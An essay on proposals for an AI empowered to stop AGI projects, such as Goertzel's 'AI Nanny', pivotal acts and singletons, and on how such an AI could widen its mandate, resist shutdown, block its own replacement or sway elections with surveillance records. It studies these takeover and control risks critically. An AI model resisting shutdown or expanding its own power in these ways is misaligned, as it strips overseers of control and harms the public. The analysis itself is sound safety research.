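# An AI empowered to stop AGI projects as itself a source of takeover and lock-in risk

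## What an AI that stops AGI projects would be and do

An enforcing AI is an AI authorized to find projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to stop them by force, cyber attack or seizure, without a human order for each action. No such system exists. The idea appears in a small literature of proposals and thought experiments by writers who expect that a carelessly built AGI could be catastrophic and doubt that governments can keep everyone from building one. Some of them conclude that only another AI could do the policing. The objection is that an AI strong enough to stop every AGI project on Earth would be very hard for anyone to stop, and so would whoever wrote its instructions.

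### The terms

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* defines AGI as a machine that matches or beats any human at every cognitive task. A looser definition, which requires the machine to do only nearly all such work, is just as useful for discussing enforcement. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the human level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" or "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one.

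Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its makers intended. In a weak system it may be only a nuisance. Muehlhauser and Helm describe how misalignment could be disastrous in an AI so much more powerful than people that they cannot keep it from achieving its goals. In the usual account, the AI must first acquire that power. An enforcing AI would have a good part of it from the start, because its makers would have given it that power deliberately.

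A takeover occurs when someone or something gains power that others can no longer remove. Either an AI or people using one can carry out a takeover. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement of power or values becomes so stable that it is very unlikely to change for a very long time.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let authorised people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. It is hard to reconcile with any attempt to make an AI's behaviour permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems, and the successors they help build, will refuse certain uses. To provide such a guarantee, designers would probably have to suppress the ability to modify the AI's goals, and many researchers consider that ability necessary for avoiding accidents. The paper also warns that a technique for locking in good principles could lock in malicious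 ones.

### The designs

Later writers credit the idea of an "AI Nanny" to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a machine more intelligent than people by roughly the margin that separates people from apes. It would have links to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would control a very large force of robots and have connections to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose its actions by calculating which of them best served an explicit set of goals, and Goertzel listed seven that its makers should build in:

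- not to alter the goals it starts with
- not to change its own general intelligence quickly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary useful things
- to prevent any technology that could endanger its pursuit of the other goals
- not to do what a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand
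- to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misreading its goals

The list covers stopping AGI projects only under its goal about dangerous technologies, which is worded much more broadly. Read literally, that goal covers a rival AGI but also a tool for switching the Nanny off. People may argue that the Nanny has misread its goals, and it ought to listen, but the list gives no one the power to change what its makers first wrote. Goertzel called his sketch highly simplified and said he was indicating a class of systems, so it would be unfair to hold him to its exact wording. Still, he put self-protection and resistance to revision into the design himself.

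Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), his contribution to a journal symposium on Chalmers's work, allows for a Nanny that would hold off the singularity "eternally" as well as one that would only delay it. Chalmers had argued that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a defeater prevents it. One kind of defeater is motivational, where those who could build more intelligent successors decide not to. Goertzel offers the Nanny as a plausible way for that to happen.

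A machine that far above human intelligence can hardly be called limited. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) classes it as a form of superintelligence, with the same control problems as any other strong AI. The paper also cites an earlier criticism by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

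One response is to build the system without general intelligence. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes a worldwide surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, meaning programs that do particular tasks well and rely on huge stores of data. He expects it to begin inside the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably in the American National Security Agency or the Chinese government. First, the agency gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and knows that it has one. It then uses the advantage to take over the world, and sets up an "AI Police" to watch for unauthorised AI research and other sources of global catastrophe, such as biological and nuclear weapons. Finally, it either bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path. Turchin writes that the plan "is not what we recommend" and that carrying it out could be both dangerous and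 immoral; his aim is to describe what a hypothetical rational agent would do. The dangers he lists include a world war, if the agency misjudges its advantage, and a totalitarian world government, if the takeover succeeds.

If the AI that stops AGI projects is a collection of narrow programs, it is unlikely to take over on its own. But the people controlling it would have more power over the rest of the world than any government has had, so their character becomes a bigger worry than misaligned machine goals.

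Turchin and his co-authors distinguish four levels of intelligence for a Nanny. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The second is a data-heavy neural network built by a large international project, or possibly an uploaded human mind running at high speed as an "AI king". The third is a network of narrow AIs that act as police, and the highest is Goertzel's machine.

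The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* sets out twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In the "Gatekeeper" scenario, people create a superintelligence to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as possible. It has no duty to cure disease or end scarcity. There are cyborgs and plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, but technological progress never recovers. The AI's narrow goal has a very broad effect because a great deal of ordinary research could contribute to a rival superintelligence. In another scenario, "1984", the halt to superintelligence is just as permanent, but no machine is in charge. A human-led surveillance state stops progress by banning certain kinds of AI research.

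Several of these cases fit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that the people living under it would hardly notice, "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", and he cautions against assuming that it would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, including their tendency to expand their own powers.

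Goertzel's Nanny is clearly a singleton, since it controls the world until it hands that control over. It is less clear whether the Gatekeeper is one, because no rival could threaten it but it might never levy a tax or draw a border. This may make little difference in practice, because an agency that can forbid every rival could start levying taxes whenever its goals called for it.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states cannot, but everything would then depend on a single decision-maker. When one state among many goes bad, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies nearby serve as a model for reform. None of these correctives would work inside a bad singleton, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make one perpetually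 stable.

### The powers, in rising order

How much of this applies to a particular enforcing AI depends on what its makers let it do. The mildest power they could give it is monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a monitoring regime run by humans. Governments would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Hardware monitors would check the chips for forbidden training and tampering, and officials would track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. The regime would also restrict research that could undermine it. An AI could read the monitors with the rest of the scheme unchanged. Turchin's police would monitor people as well as chips. They would have instruments in every research centre capable of the forbidden work and would identify the researchers who could do it.

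The next step is accusing, in which the system names a site, company or person as a suspected AGI project and people decide what to do about it. Turchin's precedent is predictive policing in New Orleans, where software from the data-analysis company Palantir used people's social network activity to pick out potential criminals for closer monitoring.

The system would then act, and it might begin by disabling computers. Turchin and his co-authors cite Stuxnet, the computer virus that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, and suggest that a virus might also destroy chip factories, shut down the internet or cut off electricity. A stronger power is sending robots to seize and hold a data centre or chip plant. The last is using force against people. Turchin and his co-authors conclude that a United Nations agency for AI control would need authority to use force to be effective, possibly including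 cyber weapons or even nuclear weapons, and that it would amount to a world government for containing AI. An AI with the same task would face the same resistance as the human agency they have in mind.

The fear of an AI takeover becomes serious once the AI is allowed to disable computers. Before that, officials can check its accusations and throw out the wrong ones before they affect the accused. An AI that can disable computers can act without that check, and the machines within its reach could include the ones people would need to inspect it, retrain it or turn it off. The boundary between accusing and acting is blurred, though, because human approval becomes a formality if accusations arrive by the thousand or rest on evidence that no official can follow.

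The threshold for abuse by the people in charge is lower, because reports from a system that watches every laboratory are very useful politically to whoever receives them, even before the system disables any machines.

### Three ways it could fail

Goertzel's essay ends with complaints he had heard about the Nanny and his replies to them. Three of the complaints correspond to different failures.

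One is a widened mandate, in which the AI prevents more than its makers intended or uses harsher means. The complaint in the essay was that nobody can specify the goals precisely, and that the Nanny might interpret loose wording against its makers' intention. A system ordered to prevent AGI might go on to forbid the chip research that makes AGI cheaper, then the encryption that could hide a project, and eventually the political party that campaigns to lift the ban.

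Another risk is that the system will not let its makers shut it down or revise it when they notice a mistake. Goertzel conceded that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution. Another critic had asked what would happen if somebody saw a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo it, and his entire answer was "Oops."

The remaining failure is entrenchment, in which the configurers (the people, company or states that set the AI's goals and hold its controls) use it to make their own rule permanent. Goertzel's critics suspected that the builders would secretly add an override to make the Nanny obey only them. He thought this was possible, and that open, international and democratic development would make it less likely. But the configurers may not need a secret override if they already hold the official controls.

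Entrenchment can happen even when the AI perfectly obeys the people responsible for it, whereas a widened mandate and a refused shutdown are failures of obedience. Turchin worries that a police system with no blind spots elsewhere might have one at its own centre, as over-centralised systems often do, and so would not watch the people there. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher, extends the concern to the AI itself. It argues that even a benevolent AI that shares human values would be a dictator if it ruled, and that no one entity should be in charge, whether a government, a laboratory or the AI. On this view, an AI's good character does not remove the need for a democratic process.

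The two kinds of failure also call for conflicting remedies. Greater corrigibility guards against the AI widening its mandate or refusing shutdown, but it makes the AI a more reliable tool for whoever controls it. An AI that could resist later orders from the people who configured it might protect everyone else from them, but it would be harder to correct if it went wrong itself.

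## The case for building one

Goertzel admitted that the AI Nanny was "odious". He thought government was odious too, and necessary for much the same reason: people are dangerous to one another, and more so as their tools improve. He argued that people didn't need a government in the Stone Age and hadn't needed an AI Nanny until recently, but that technology was now creating both the need for one and the means of building it.

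### Goertzel's argument

Goertzel came to the idea after considering alternatives that he thought would not work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only the most dangerous lines of research. Goertzel doubted that regulators, whom he considered slow and unsophisticated, could enforce such fine distinctions. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt, but Goertzel expected that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals would stay favourable to people however often it rewrote itself. Goertzel agreed that this would be ideal but thought that nobody had any idea how to do it.

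He summarised his argument in five premises:

- It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology, even if one wanted to.
- As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and forestall radically dangerous events.
- Building an AI Nanny is a much easier technical problem than building something with a predictably high chance of bringing about a good singularity.
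- A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The last premise is a value judgement, and the others are factual claims that Goertzel considered likely but not certain. He concluded that trying to build an AI Nanny is "probably a good idea". That conclusion didn't settle whether anyone could succeed, but he guessed that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might do it in a couple of decades.

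The argument needs a further premise, that the world would be better off with the Nanny than without it. The premise about technical difficulty compares the Nanny with a benevolent superintelligence, and a machine can be easier to build than that and still be more dangerous than having no such machine. Goertzel came close to supplying the missing premise when he answered his critics. He wrote that the question was not whether the project was absolutely safe but "whether it's better than the alternatives", and he invited readers to name a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic. That is a fair challenge, but a critic's failure to meet it would not show that the Nanny is the better option.

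If nobody can halt the advance of technology, nobody can hold back rival AGI projects during the decades it takes to build the Nanny. A commenter on Goertzel's essay called the race a coin toss, since someone else would be building an AGI at the same time. The Nanny would itself be an AGI, so leaked research from the project could help its rivals.

The value judgement against very long-term constraints is also a problem for the Nanny. Goertzel used it to rule out a permanent ban on new technology, but most people would consider his own plan very long-term too, since the machine would hold off superintelligence for 200 years and he suggested launching it again for another couple of hundred if the hard problems were still unsolved.

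So the premises make a better case for studying the idea than for carrying it out. Goertzel may have agreed. He described his essay as a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and said people should get a feel for how such a system behaved before giving it too much power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), offers a more careful counterpart to the premise that small groups will be able to do ever greater damage. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has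 sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and people might accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction.

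The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to virtually rule out highly illegal acts by small groups. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

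To show how these features combine, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because the idea would leak or another physicist would rediscover it. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal. The threat of punishment would not deter people who are willing to die. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little, because halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent. For many of them, even half the number would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining option is preventive policing so effective that it catches almost everyone who starts preparing an attack. Even that would fail if some states declined to police their own people, so global governance would also have to be able to compel them.

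Other dangers come from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do something destructive. If one state could destroy another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and suffer little in return, mutual fear might push each to strike first. Effective global governance would solve this problem, but watching citizens more closely would not. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the same class, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

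AGI might move from one class towards the other. While only a few large companies and states can build it, the problem is mainly getting them to coordinate. If it becomes cheap to build, the problem will resemble the homemade bomb, except that a builder could do harm through overconfidence alone, without wanting to hurt anyone. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step on their own, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. If 100 groups could build a dangerous AGI and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 500 groups, it is over 99 per cent.

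This is a strong argument for some kind of enforcement but a weaker one for an enforcing AI, because the policing Bostrom describes leaves the decisions to people. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. When it detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a human officer, who may ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

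A supporter of an enforcing AI therefore also has to argue that human officers would be too slow, too few or too unreliable to stop an AGI project. Bostrom's discussion of timing gives this claim some support. He thinks that a disaster might come with only hours or days of warning, and that the means of prevention would have to exist already. But he concludes that states might build the surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly idle, with people still in charge.

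Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, it gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a real reason that others may outweigh. He deliberately does not weigh most of those other reasons, including the danger of totalitarianism.

### Whether human monitoring would fall behind

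Much of the case for automating enforcement depends on people being unable to keep up with the technology themselves. Goertzel expected them to fall behind, but also expected surveillance to improve very quickly. When a critic objected that the Nanny's surveillance network would be too hard to build, Goertzel cited the writer David Brin's prediction that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. Bostrom likewise sees a fast and robust trend towards states being able to monitor their citizens, at least in the physical world. He is less sure about the digital world, where encryption and anonymity tools are spreading. If both are right, a lack of information may not be the main difficulty. People could still fall behind because they cannot interpret all of it or act on it quickly enough.

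Better algorithms let AGI developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a project that once needed an enormous data centre may later fit into a small one. If the requirement halves every *h* years, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 100,000 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* years. The halving times below are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out improvements in the chips themselves.

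| Time for the requirement to halve | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 17,700 | about 3,100 |
| 1 year | about 3,100 | about 100 |
| 6 months | about 100 | fewer than 1 |

A regime that monitors only large chip clusters, like the one in *The Closing Window*, could last a decade or more at the slowest of these rates, though it would have to keep lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins. At the fastest rate, within five years it would be looking for projects that fit in an ordinary office.

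Algorithmic efficiency may not keep improving at a constant rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports empirical evidence that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, where each improvement is harder to find than the last, and significantly accelerate progress. If automated research made algorithms more efficient at an increasing rate, any halving time estimated from past data would overstate how much time inspectors have.

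However, algorithms improve through research by people and machines, which a monitoring regime could restrict along with chips. Goertzel largely excluded this possibility by assuming that nobody can halt the advance of technology. But slowing one field is a much smaller task than halting all technology, and Bostrom, who thinks a general halt is hopeless, still considers it sensible to hold back particularly dangerous lines of work. Inspectors would also have better tools, such as AI systems that compare chip sales with electricity use but have no authority to act.

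The premise is plausible over the long run if efficiency research continues freely. It is much less certain for the first years of a serious monitoring regime, when a dangerous project might still need equipment that is hard to hide. If 100 chips do become enough for such a project, enforcement will be more intrusive, because the enforcer, whether human or machine, will have to look inside offices and homes.

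### Leaving the disaster to someone else

Another argument for building an enforcing AI concerns a group that has almost built an AGI and wants to be careful with it. Defenders of pivotal acts think such a group could make a serious mistake by deciding never to use its AI to stop anyone else. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a pivotal act as a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's best-known example is to "burn all GPUs", the processors that developers use to train AI.

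Critch objects to one group doing this alone and would rather have many institutions bring about the change together. In the discussion under his post, Rob B, a defender of pivotal acts, replied that a "safer" action can mean one that is "less likely to cause a bad outcome" or one that is "less likely to be followed by a bad outcome". When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing led to far more harm than the tests would have done.

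A laboratory that refuses to build an enforcing AI cannot cause a takeover with one, but its refusal saves nobody if a less careful laboratory then releases an AGI that kills everyone. Rob B expects that, once some group knows how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless something stops it first. He also expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones, so every unnecessary check on a careful project makes it more likely to finish too late or to cut corners. He still favours slowing down the whole field today, and his first rule for any AGI project is not to destroy the world itself.

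The distinction is sound and applies to any decision not to act, but the conclusion depends on the facts. A careful group that is far behind cannot perform a pivotal act, and one that is far ahead has time for extra checks. The argument is strongest for a group that is narrowly ahead, knows it, and can be confident that its AI will do as intended. A group that has had to hurry will find it hard to be that confident.

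The argument also has to cover ongoing enforcement. If somebody destroyed every GPU in the world, factories could make more, so whoever did it would need a way to keep stopping new projects for as long as the danger lasted. Rob B suggests a less destructive alternative, which would still involve a standing enforcement body. An AGI would help create fast-running digital copies of the best human thinkers, who would then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally when one became dangerous.

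Gentler-sounding proposals may involve just as much force. Critch's example of a change that many institutions could make together is an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he chose the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vagueness makes other plans sound less frightening than they would be.

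Rob B guesses that, if the future is saved, there is roughly a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a distributed process saves it. One of his opponents guesses about the same chance for planned pivotal acts. The opponent attributes the gap partly to different estimates of how likely disaster is by default, since people who think it almost certain will accept riskier remedies. Rob B compares a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock, rather than a desperate gamble, and sees the dispute as being about whether any such act is necessary or would work.

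### Whether a limited AI is easier to build safely

The case assumes that someone can build an enforcing AI that works as intended before anyone can build a fully trustworthy superintelligence. Goertzel found the opposite view "wholly implausible". A Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly and radically modifying itself, which raises philosophical as well as technical problems. It would also become far more intelligent than its makers, creating uncertainty he thought almost impossible to remove. The Nanny would avoid the worst of both problems by staying only moderately above human intelligence and hardly modifying itself. He considered building it "merely" a very large and very difficult engineering project.

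Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the essay on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded. Althaus understood Yudkowsky's institute to believe that anyone able to build the Nanny could probably build a Friendly AI as well. One reader, Vladimir Nesov, thought the Nanny looked even harder to build, because the usual difficulties of Friendly AI applied about as strongly and its makers would also be asking it to grant a specific wish. He presumably meant that any AI with so much power must avoid ruining the things people value, so a narrow mandate adds a requirement and saves no work. Another reader, MinibearRex, argued that anyone who can program exact goals into a smarter-than-human machine can already state the whole of human morality, and would be insanely reckless to give it less.

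MinibearRex concludes too much, since being able to specify one goal precisely does not mean being able to specify all of them. Nesov's argument is harder to answer. A narrow goal is safe in a weak machine because the machine can do little damage pursuing it, but an enforcing AI has to be able to overpower well-defended projects.

The reader jimrandomh was more sympathetic. He thought a temporary cap on an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, but he saw little benefit in capping a machine that has full control of the world, because it could still drift from its original values as the world changed and the definitions in its goals applied differently. He also thought Goertzel's safeguards were much harder to get right than they appeared. For example, one safeguard bars actions that a strong majority would oppose, but whether people object to an action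 depends on how it is presented. A clever machine could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces or choose one too complicated for anyone to understand. People might also come to trust the machine so much that they objected to nothing. And if it listens to people who say it has misread its goals, someone may talk it into a worse reading.

Some of these objections apply less to an AI that only stops AGI projects than to the Nanny, which also has to abolish disease and scarcity. The enforcing AI has fewer goals to get wrong, and it might need less intelligence. Oscar Cunningham, another of Althaus's readers, pointed out that anyone with the Nanny's robots and its connections to buildings, factories and cars could do a lot of good with only mildly intelligent software. But an enforcing AI still has to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary computing while the people running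 the project do their best to deceive it.

Will Newsome suggested that the two camps were imagining different machines. He thought LessWrong readers pictured an AGI as essentially a computer program that pursues its goals as written, however absurd the result, whereas people who thought like Goertzel pictured something at least partly like a person, which would understand an instruction in the ordinary way. Newsome offered this only as a hypothesis, but it explains a lot of the disagreement. Someone who expects a literal-minded optimiser will see every gap in the mandate as a possible catastrophe, while someone who expects a machine with reasonable judgement will assume it would resolve most gaps by asking.

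Goertzel said his claim depended on how the AI worked. He was confident about systems with explicit goals that designers could write and inspect, and he expected AGI to arrive in that form. He thought the problem might be more serious for a system modelled closely on the human brain, if its designers poorly understood its inner workings. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and developers cannot simply read their goals. In that respect they are closer to the case that worried him. But they have learned from human writing and usually understand ordinary instructions, which makes them more like the person-like machine in Newsome's account. An enforcing AI would also have to reliably follow the instructions it understood.

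## The case that it would widen its mandate and resist shutdown

An AI could follow its instructions exactly and still end up controlling far more than its makers intended. Suppose several governments build an enforcing AI and give it the single goal of ensuring that nobody creates an AGI in the next fifty years. They expect it to raid a few secret data centres, but other ways of achieving the goal would work better.

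### From AGI projects to the enforcer's own replacement

At first the AI does what the governments intended. It finds a company training a forbidden system and disables the computers. The company starts again elsewhere, because chips are still on sale and the methods are published. Cutting off the supply is more reliable than chasing each new project, so the AI starts restricting chip factories and research on more efficient algorithms. If some of that research continues and reduces the computing power needed to build AGI, the AI has to monitor smaller computers and more of the people who write software for them.

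The AI would also have a reason to act against people who want to repeal the ban. Suppose its raids have cut the chance of a secret AGI to 0.1 per cent a year, and an opposition party has a 10 per cent chance of winning the next election and lifting the ban. If a legal AGI would then be 50 per cent likely, the party adds 5 percentage points to the risk, fifty times as much as a year of secret projects. The better the AI gets at catching secret projects, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from lawful politics. It could influence the election without arresting anyone, since its surveillance records would probably contain embarrassing material to use against most of the candidates.

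The goal of stopping AGI projects eventually rules out replacing the enforcer, unless the goal includes an exception for a successor. Any AI that could take over the enforcer's work would have to be about as capable, which would make it an AGI or close to one, so building it would count as an AGI project. The same could be true of a major upgrade, or of an auditing tool capable enough to tell whether the enforcer is lying. Goertzel's Nanny had an exception of this kind, an instruction to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

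A good objection to this sequence is that the governments in the example went wrong by giving their AI an outcome to achieve. If they could write a list of offences and permitted responses, they could have the AI follow that instead. A traffic officer doesn't try to abolish cars, because the officer's duty is to fine speeding drivers, not to bring about a world without speeding. An AI that followed such a list would likewise have no reason to care who wins an election.

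### Why the boundary of AGI is hard to draw

Campaigners sometimes define the AI they want to ban as any system that could lead to human extinction. This definition makes the purpose of a ban clear, but it rests on an outcome, and a law has to apply before the harm occurs. An AI enforcing this definition would have to predict which projects might end in extinction. Because even a tiny chance of extinction is very serious, the AI could justify stopping almost any capable program.

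Nuclear agreements mostly avoid the problem by relying on quantities that inspectors can measure, but there is no equivalent measurement for general intelligence. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, and missile export controls single out missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

Computing power is the easiest substitute to measure, but a fixed limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other machines or acquiring resources without help, address the concern more directly. But somebody has to build the system before anyone can test it, and a system that has these abilities might escape during the test. Lawmakers could reverse the burden of proof and forbid every system whose makers can't prove it lacks such abilities, but that would ban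 a great deal of ordinary software along with AGI.

Human law gets by with vague terms partly because society can absorb the mistakes. A court that confuses manslaughter with murder does a serious injustice, but it doesn't endanger civilisation. Precise terms are a problem too, because people work around them. Large companies arrange their finances to avoid as much tax as they can without committing tax evasion, and AI developers would similarly work around a limit on computing power, perhaps by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. The drafters would probably respond with a catch-all clause that forbids anything else likely to lead to AGI.

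The catch-all clause undoes the benefit of having a list, because it gives the AI an outcome to prevent and lets it decide what contributes to that outcome. Chips and efficiency research contribute. So does a campaign for repeal, if "attempting to build AGI" includes preparing to do it legally. A replacement for the enforcer would be banned under almost any definition. A human agency could also interpret the same clause too broadly, but courts could overrule it, whereas an enforcing AI acts on its own interpretation without waiting for anyone's approval.

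### Instrumental goals

An AI could seek more control without ambition or a survival instinct, because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. Aims pursued for this reason are called instrumental goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the tendencies to pursue them "drives" and argued that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracted them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot places no value on its own survival, but it has a reason to avoid being unplugged because it couldn't win any more games.

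Critics put Omohundro's argument to Goertzel, who called the paper an instant classic but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing for survival against others of roughly equal intelligence and power. He argued that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got a rival AI past its defences or the Nanny met alien minds. He also dismissed the worry that power would corrupt the Nanny, arguing that the saying describes human psychology and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them.

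The point about corruption is fair, but the chess robot resists being unplugged because of the goal it already has, not because its goals have changed. It would resist even without rivals, as long as someone might unplug it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved something similar in a model with a single agent. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. The paper defines the power of a state as roughly the average reward an agent could earn from there, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average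 reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Suppose an agent could settle in any of 99 states while running, but has only one state when off, which it cannot leave. If a reward function gives all 100 states different values, and those values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the off state gets the highest value in only 1 per cent of the shuffles. In the other 99 per cent, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better not to let a ghost eat the player immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

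Goertzel's reply doesn't answer the worry about shutdown. It may partly answer the worry about endless accumulation, since a machine with no equals has less need to keep arming itself. But he added that the Nanny's goals would include keeping itself smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. It would lack rivals because it kept preventing people from creating them, which is the behaviour critics fear.

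The theorems are about optimal policies in simplified environments, and real AI systems are rarely optimal. They also give equal weight to every permutation of the rewards, although designers choose rewards with some care and could choose one that favours shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews attempts to close the gap between the theory and real systems. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers whose goals can be swapped for others. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. But Turner has also argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and whether they represent shutdown as a loss is an open empirical question.

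An enforcer that really pursued the goal of fifty years without AGI would have a reason to stay on if nothing else were ready to take over, because switching it off would make failure more likely. Since the goal is known, statistical claims about what most goals would favour matter less.

### The off-switch game

One way to remove this reason is to make the AI unsure whether its own plans are any good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

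A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* after replacing every negative value with zero. A robot that doesn't wait must decide whether to act or switch itself off using only the average of *U*, so it can expect at most max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worth less than that, for the same reason that free information never hurts someone who knows how to use it.

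Suppose the enforcing AI finds a data centre that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being a secret AGI project. Disabling it is worth 10 if it is one, and −12 if the computers belong to a hospital network instead. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If a well-informed official can veto the attack, the AI gets 10 when the project is real and 0 when it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The official's judgement adds 4.8, which is the expected harm to the hospitals that the veto prevents.

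The advantage depends on the AI being unsure and the official being good at deciding. Suppose the official makes the wrong decision a fraction *q* of the time, whether the target is an AGI project or a hospital network. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *q*) − 4.8*q*, and it stops being better than acting once *q* exceeds about 44 per cent. That threshold allows for a lot of human error, but it falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident.

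| AI's confidence that the target is an AGI project | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect official | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | about 44% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 | about 6% |
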